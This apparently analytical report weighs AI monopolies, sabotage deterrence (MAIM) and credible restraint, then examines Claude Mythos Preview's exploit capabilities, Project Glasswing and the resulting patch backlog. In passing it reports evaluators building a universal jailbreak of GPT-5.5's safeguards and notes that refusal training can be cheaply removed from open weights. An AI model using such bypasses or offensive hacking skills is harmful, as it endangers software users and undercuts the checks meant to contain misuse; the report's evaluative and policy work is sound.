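In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for an AI monopoly would provoke an attack. They opposed an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, which in their view assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, or the risk that a careless project kills everyone, without trying to stop the programme.

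Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. Other states wouldn't trust its promises, and even its allies would worry that it might lose control of the system. Rivals would also be able to interfere, because a leading AI project needs chips worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and most AI companies guard their secrets badly. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

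The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other side several chances to back down. To keep the conflict under control, governments would explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, accept inspections and avoid fortifying their AI projects too heavily.

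MAIM reverses the roles of classic preventive war. When the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union or China, it already had the bomb and the other country was building one. Under MAIM, the country that is behind attacks the one in front. Powell's theory covers both cases because it depends on whose position is about to get worse. In the late 1940s that was the United States, which was going to lose its monopoly. In an AI race it would be China, which can defend itself today but might be helpless after an American breakthrough. The most dangerous period also moves from the end of the monopoly to the time before it begins.

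### Could rivals see it coming and stop it?

A state can't sabotage a project in time if it doesn't know how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can judge a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less money and equipment than its American competitors used. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

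False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and sabotage it needlessly, or it might miss a new design and find that China has won. Missing a real breakthrough looks like the worse mistake, so a nervous government will be inclined to attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and so has its own reason to move first.

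Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. This is a fair answer about the source of the danger, but it doesn't explain how to get the inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't make that threat credible without inspections to show it what its rivals are doing.

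States also have to agree on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a threshold of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI considers this far too late, and expects AI to take over research so gradually that no single step will seem to justify a war. An earlier threshold is difficult to set because AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research. Developers have also been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws.

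Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give a project months or years to get from automated research to superintelligence, which is long enough to react. They also argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because other governments may not have wanted to black out the United States in peacetime, whereas leading AI companies very much want to build better AI.

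A state that carried out its threat of sabotage could start the war it was trying to avoid. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point to the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to a related objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), whose RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the bid for domination is the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence against it. Each government could sincerely believe that it was the one defending itself, which would make escalation more likely.

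Sabotage may also fail. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If someone spoils the latest version of a model, its developers can go back to an earlier one. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. MIRI admits the sample is limited.

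Rehman and colleagues' more basic objection is that a state that gives in to the threat is certain to lose its AI project, while a state that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. To deter a state, the threat therefore has to include something worse than losing the project, such as a serious risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if a rival pressed on, because the rival would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They still think no state would press on in the face of such a response, but if one did, MAIM would only delay it.

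Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If the comparison holds, sabotage may gain some time but leave the saboteur knowing less about what the other side is doing, since inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 bombing.

In December 2025, IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney published a rough estimate that gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to end its great-power status or Communist Party rule. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. That makes about a 25 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that MAIM works as a prediction, and a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses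 to back down. These are one person's guesses, but by his figures the dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the one Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

### Doubts that a lead would be decisive

Other sceptics question whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, and a RAND group led by Jim Mitre, for the view that this would require several demanding technical conditions. The leader would have to limit its rival's retaliation to a level it could bear. A country with 300 nuclear warheads that lost 98 per cent of them in a surprise attack would still have six, and few governments would accept the loss of six cities. Delaney adds that a state certain of winning might still decide a war was not worth fighting, since it would take resources away from an economy that AI was making much richer.

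Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead. They describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of steady progress in which China was only about six months behind the United States. China could also steal a leading model, although it might have too few chips to use it fully.

If the sceptics are right, countries have less to fear from coming second. *Against racing to AGI* argues that without a decisive advantage, the winner couldn't dominate all the other countries combined, and they might eventually catch up. If both sides believed this, the rival would have less reason to attack and the leader less reason to hurry.

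Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of forecasts of preventive war, and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash offer a framework of variables that affect the risk and consider wars to secure the benefits of AI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. The nuclear record gives some support to the low estimates, because governments have discussed preventive attacks far more often than they have carried them out.

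Some RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends that countries become more resilient, and is inspired by the steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missiles that could survive a surprise attack gave both sides less reason to shoot first. Similarly, a country that could cope with being second in AI would have less reason to race or to attack the leader.

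### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest asked in February 2026 whether the United States could reassure its rivals instead of giving up its lead. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten another country's survival, even when AI would make it easy to do so. The United States would have to convince its rivals before it gained that power, because they would need to decide by then whether to attack.

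Such a promise runs into the commitment problem. Overwhelming power could free the United States from its dependence on trade and allies, and the country's leaders or their aims could change. A good record offers little reassurance, since no government has ever had this much power.

States usually make promises and threats believable by accepting costs. Following earlier work on international relations, Patell and Guest sort these costs by when a state incurs them and whether the amount depends on what the state does later.

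| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Paid later | Instalment cost | Tying hands |

Building a military base abroad is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. A public promise ties a government's hands, because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. A reducible cost is like a deposit that the government pays now and can recover later if it behaves in a certain way.

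An example with invented numbers shows why some of these work better than others. Suppose that dominating its rival is worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave each side 4 worse off. The restrained government will accept a sunk cost of up to 4 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive government will accept up to 14, because it avoids the war and also gets its chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing about which kind of government it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

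Tying hands can work because a government suffers the penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is 3, the aggressive government breaks the promise and still gains 7. If the penalty is 12, even the aggressive government does better by keeping the promise, so the rival no longer needs to know its intentions. But it is hard to make the penalty larger than the value of domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other countries would have little power to punish a state that could dominate them.

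Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. The deposit wouldn't rely on voters or reputation, because the host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a deposit that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer, and an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force.

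The strongest kind of promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, makes the attack impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help with conquest even if the government orders them to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would also have to check that the known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Even a harmless system might invent something that the armed forces could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. A restriction that no successor could ever remove would also be risky, because people might have chosen it badly.

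Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon has to detect an attack, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that switches itself off over certain territory is more practical because it only has to determine its location.

The government could take more ordinary measures now, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat lasting, or expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-assisted attack might be over sooner. New rules about AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming. Patell and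 Guest think that each measure is weak alone but that several together might be enough.

They don't expect any of this to satisfy a rival that is sure the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it against them. Real governments will probably be less certain. Suppose domination would do the rival 20 units of harm and a preventive war 4, and the war would reliably prevent domination. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent (4 ÷ 20). If it is sure the United States will gain the power, American promises have to bring the perceived chance of abuse below 20 per cent to prevent an attack.

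Now suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it if it is, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall risk is 24 per cent, and the rival attacks. If promises reduce the chance of abuse to 60 per cent, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent and the rival doesn't attack.

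Uncertainty can also make states less restrained. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state may attack because it can't tell what its rival is hiding, and MIRI warns that governments may assume the worst when the stakes are this high. Patell and Guest's argument is most persuasive when the rival doubts that an overwhelming advantage is possible, and less so when it suspects a secret programme.

### Which predictions apply to hacking alone

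Bostrom's singleton and Amodei's durable lead both require AI that can greatly speed up AI research, which a model that is only good at hacking can't do. MAIM also depends mainly on the fear of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberweapons under "subnuclear dominance", separately from the "strategic monopoly" that would let one state reshape the world, but they list highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the critical capabilities to watch, along with expert-level virology and automated AI research.

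Hacking alone could give a decisive advantage if it could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. MIRI uses a cyberweapon that could do this as an example of how an acceptable AI project might quickly become a threat. Delaney doubts that such a weapon would work, because a country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety applies whether or not anyone could use the model to dominate the world, because a company a few months ahead in hacking can delay its model's release while others repair their software. The warnings about theft and gradual, hard-to-predict progress also apply to a hacking model. A promise of restraint should be easier to believe in this case, because a country whose only new advantage is better hacking still needs trade and allies. A foreclosure guarantee would be harder to give, since removing a model's hacking ability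 might also make it worse at ordinary programming.

A monopoly on AI hacking could also undermine MAIM, which depends on each side being able to sabotage the other. The sole holder could use its model to break into rival AI projects and to find weaknesses in its own. Its rivals would then have less chance of stopping it with a cyberattack, and might have to choose between bombing its data centres and doing nothing.

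## Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it mainly to organisations that would use it for defence. This was a small-scale version of Aschenbrenner's plan for a far more powerful AI, in which the developer would get ahead and then use part of the lead to work on safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar hacking skills in six to eighteen months. If defenders could repair the world's most important software before then, that would be good evidence that a monopoly can make everyone safer.

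### What the model could do

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working unsupervised. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way to take over a computer remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

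The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that many other programs rely on. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to exploit. A thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen problems besides the 27-year-old one.

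Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It grades the worst crash a model can cause on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. It also failed at times, as when it found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but couldn't produce a working exploit.

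Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because almost all the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. For some findings it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, so that anyone can check later that the company had the document in April. It also hired security contractors to read 198 of the model's reports, and in 89 per cent of them the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model.

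The British testers at AISI provided independent evidence. Their expert-level tasks require a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, it finished three times and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model faced no defenders and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. Its failure on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first.

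### How long the monopoly lasted

On 30 April AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, a new model from OpenAI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks and finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did much better.

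| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% (73% in the first report) | 71.4% | not given |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in a later report) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | not completed | not completed | 3 of 10 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the difference on the expert tasks is within the margin of error. AISI's figure for Mythos Preview had changed by more than that between the two reports. If the capability threshold is success on the expert tasks or finishing The Last Ones, Anthropic's publicly known monopoly lasted 23 days at most. Its private monopoly began earlier, since many partners had already used the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement.

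If the threshold is finishing Cooling Tower, Anthropic still had a monopoly in May. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. Epoch AI explains that AISI had first tested an early version, while Anthropic's partners had the stronger one from 7 April. The apparent tie in April was therefore between GPT-5.5 and a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the partners were using.

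Ten attempts per model are too few to show much about which is better. If two models each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing The Last Ones, their totals would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. If each had a 15 per cent chance on Cooling Tower, a gap that wide would appear about a tenth of the time. Better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead comes from an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen cyber tests. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range three to thirteen) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). That suggests a gap between the two of three or four months of ordinary progress, though the ranges overlap.

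While progress is this fast, a monopoly on any fixed level of capability will probably be short. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both new models then exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, a company one doubling behind the leader would reach the leader's present level in about five months, although the leader may be able to complete harder tasks by then.

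GPT-5.5 was also easier to get. Anyone could use it through ChatGPT, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, and vetted defenders could apply for a version with fewer restrictions. In six hours, AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak, a way around those safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Some people outside Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have had the capability by the end of April.

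### Was the capability exaggerated?

The security writer Bruce Schneier thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) also pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well when the user gave it more help. In June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the original announcement a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

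Epoch AI's review, published three days later, supports part of this. It found a clear jump in the model's ability to develop exploits but could not establish how much better it was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because Anthropic had just given people a lot of money to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

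Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, provides a better comparison because it tried both generations of model. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla had presumably already fixed some of the easy ones using the earlier model. But nobody outside Mozilla knows whether it spent the same effort each time. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers but said the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

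Mythos Preview had a different result with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data whose code other AI tools had already scanned. It reported five flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, and his colleagues spent hours checking them and concluded that one was a real flaw of low severity. Stenberg saw "no evidence" that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, which makes it a very hard test, but the result suggests that older tools, used thoroughly, can find most of what Mythos Preview finds.

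AISLE's test of small models supports the same conclusion, though it was easier than a real search. Anthropic itself accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were dangerous. This can still save defenders a great deal of time, because a person has to check each report.

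The important result for stability is that Anthropic's monopoly was much more on exploiting flaws than on finding them. In April 2026, a rival could already use other models to search Western software for weaknesses. Defenders could do the same without waiting for Anthropic to choose them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's plan, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

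Nine of the eleven named partners were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chip and network-equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are American. Several compete with one another, and most make software or equipment that a large part of the world depends on. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials beforehand on what the model could do in attack and defence.

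Krishnan objected that the partners were already among the best-defended companies in the world. A town's water authority or a regional hospital had no announced way to get the model. Most such organisations also lacked the money and staff to act quickly on anything it found, so access alone would not have helped them much. Krishnan wanted to reserve part of the $100 million for them and have a federal agency distribute it.

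On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours software suppliers over the organisations that use their software. A company that makes software for thousands of hospitals may qualify, but a single hospital almost certainly won't, so it has to wait for the supplier's patches.

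In August Anthropic found a way to help more defenders without giving them the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have a successor, Mythos 5, scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches. They couldn't talk to the model directly, which made it harder to ask for an exploit. This partly answers Krishnan's earlier point that nobody can share the defensive skill without the offensive one. Customers still learn where the flaws are, but only in their own code. Anthropic also promised another $35 million in credits for open-source security.

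### More flaws than people can fix

After a month, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

These companies own the code, pay engineers to fix it and can issue updates themselves. Open-source projects often depend on volunteer maintainers, who also have to deal with large numbers of poor reports that other people have generated with AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

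Anthropic publishes figures for the open-source work. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early numbers of reports and patches on a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
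| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week and they patched about 23. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting.

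In May Anthropic blamed the low number partly on timing. By convention, a software maker has 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and that period had barely begun. Many of the November reports were also recent, but even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, fewer than 40 per cent of those early flaws would have had a known patch after more than five months. Some of the rest may not be real flaws, and Anthropic may have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

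Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes and calls the gap between findings and fixes a "staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces that number to Anthropic's public list, which marks 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its article by advertising its products. The total of 629 is the better measure of repair, but it is still small beside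 5,087.

Part of the trouble is the quality of the reports. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck says that, of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, so attackers can see the same information as the maintainers.

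Carefully checking AI findings before reporting them seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Cornelißen's group sent 120 checked findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 per cent of them. Both efforts are tiny compared with Anthropic's programme, which the company says is limited by the human time that checking takes. Giving the same experts more money for AI searches won't produce more repairs if they are already too busy to read the results.

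The backlog is also a danger because someone could steal it. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Even after allowing for duplicates and withdrawn findings, Anthropic was probably holding at least two thousand confirmed flaws that the maintainers didn't know about. Anthropic wants these flaws fixed, whereas the NSA kept EternalBlue secret in order to use it, but a thief would gain much the same advantage in either case.

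Others may also find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Such a sudden jump may partly reflect late record-keeping. But if most of these duplicates are flaws that somebody else reported first, AI searches overlap a good deal, and a criminal or spy could be among those searching.

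Releasing a patch carries a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, so projects have to release fixes faster. Organisations had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry, but they may have much less time when attackers use an AI model to compare the code.

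In April, ChinaTalk's guests proposed judging Glasswing after six months by whether its partners had patched about 10,000 serious flaws and made intruders' work harder. After almost seven months, the known total for open-source software was 629 patches, counting flaws of every severity. The partners may have fixed many thousands more in their own products, but outsiders can't count those. The head start has clearly made Firefox and some other well-funded products safer. For software maintained by volunteers, it has so far produced many more bug reports than fixes.

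### Systems that are hard to repair

Some software will stay vulnerable however long the head start lasts. Krishnan points out that a hospital can't easily update a device inside a patient's body, and a nuclear plant can't halt its reactor every time somebody finds a flaw. Patching one email program may require changes to an open-source component that dozens of other programs use, and somebody has to make sure none of them breaks. About 85 per cent of America's critical infrastructure is privately owned, and Congress has failed for two decades to make the owners share information about threats.

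Fixing most of a system's flaws can leave it almost as easy to break into as before. Suppose a water company has ten flaws that an attacker's model could find, any one of which would let the attacker in. If the company has a 90 per cent chance of fixing each flaw, the chance that at least one stays open is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At 99 per cent, it is still about 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attackers usually need several flaws in a row, which favours the defender.

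Defenders can also make a flaw harder to reach. ChinaTalk's guests recommended separating the computers that run machinery from the office network. This requires no AI, but many operators have never done it. The guests recalled that American banks could have bought protection before Iran's attacks in 2012 but took security seriously only afterwards. Krishnan would give a regulator the power to order urgent repairs, as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He admits that some systems will never have a patch and wants manual backups for those. Manual backups, such as pumps that a town can run by hand, would reduce the harm that whoever holds the best model could do.

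### Did attacks increase?

The available evidence doesn't show whether hacking attacks increased overall in 2026. The most relevant figures, from VulnCheck, cover only flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck found 442 of these among the 93,450 flaws publicly recorded that year, and knew of two that had been exploited.

VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. It could equally mean that Glasswing worked, if makers patched most of the flaws before attackers learned of them. The count also misses undetected attacks, and skilled spies try to avoid detection. It doesn't cover flaws that attackers found for themselves either.

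Sceptics make a similar argument from GPT-5.5, whose public release didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was much better at developing exploits, so GPT-5.5's release doesn't show that releasing that version would have been safe. OpenAI's safeguards, even if imperfect, may also have helped prevent a catastrophe.

Even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to interpret. The United States had been at war with Iran since February 2026, and at about the time of Anthropic's announcement Platformer pointed to a report that Iran had hacked American water and energy utilities. Attackers were also using AI before Mythos Preview. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored groups had used an earlier Claude model against about thirty organisations. Comparing similar organisations with and without early access to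 Mythos Preview would be more informative, but Anthropic chose its partners because they were unusually important, which also makes them more attractive targets.

If the threshold is finishing The Last Ones, more than one company had the capability from the end of April. Events during most of 2026 can therefore show only what happens when several companies have the capability and restrict it. They provide little evidence about whether a monopoly prevents attacks.

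### Is it like the atomic bomb?

Amodei has kept copies of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb on the coffee tables at Anthropic for years. Krishnan also draws the comparison with the bomb, though he accepts that no software exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. In his view, the bomb let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and Mythos could give almost anyone that power. He also thinks the makers of both weapons may be unable to control them.

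This argument is mainly about what happens after a monopoly ends. Krishnan most fears criminals and other small groups getting a model like Mythos, so by his own reasoning the period when only Anthropic and its partners had it was safer. His claim about coercion is also doubtful, for the same reason that earlier hacking tools made poor threats. A model that can find another flaw makes the threat more durable, but the rival still can't be sure that the next attack will work.

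Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Mythos hadn't changed his view that hacking is a way to gain an advantage quietly. He thought a state with such a model might gain some prestige, and "maybe even deterrent value", but would do better to use it for intelligence or to place hidden access in an opponent's networks, because nobody else would know about the flaws it found. A state that wanted the model for offence would keep it secret. Michael Sulmeyer similarly said it is "pretty open season" for a sole attacker whose victims don't know what to look for.

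Buchanan advises Anthropic and contributed to its technical report on the model, so he isn't a neutral judge of the company, but his argument about secrecy still makes sense. Anthropic announced the model and reported flaws, which made some of them useless for attack. A company secretly working for American intelligence would have had little reason to do that. In Patell and Guest's terms, this is a foreclosure guarantee, since nobody can use a flaw against a system whose owner has patched it. The guarantee is limited because a rival can't see the flaws Anthropic hasn't reported or check whether American agencies have a copy of the model. Anthropic's announcement also said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", which was unlikely to reassure Beijing.

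Quiet espionage can still cause a crisis if the victim discovers it, especially if the intruder could do physical damage. In 2016, Russian hackers tried to manipulate industrial equipment automatically in Ukraine, but managed only a short blackout. Buchanan thought Mythos or the next model might be able to manipulate such equipment. Within weeks, the newer version of Mythos had completed the Cooling Tower test, though nobody was defending that network.

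The nuclear comparison is weakest when it comes to knowing who has the weapon. The United States revealed its bomb by destroying two cities in 1945, and when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, an American aircraft picked up dust from the explosion five days later. Training a model and searching for flaws leave no evidence as obvious as this. Anthropic was the first known holder of this capability, but if Buchanan is right that a government intent on offence would say nothing, nobody outside the intelligence services can be certain that Anthropic was the only one.

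## How far the company and the US government controlled the capability

A monopoly can keep the peace only if its holder controls how it is used. President Truman had that control in July 1948, when he refused to hand the atomic bombs to the armed forces. Nobody had that control over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used the model anyway. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all customers worldwide.

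### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national-security work but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to describe the dispute that followed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department soon set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products.

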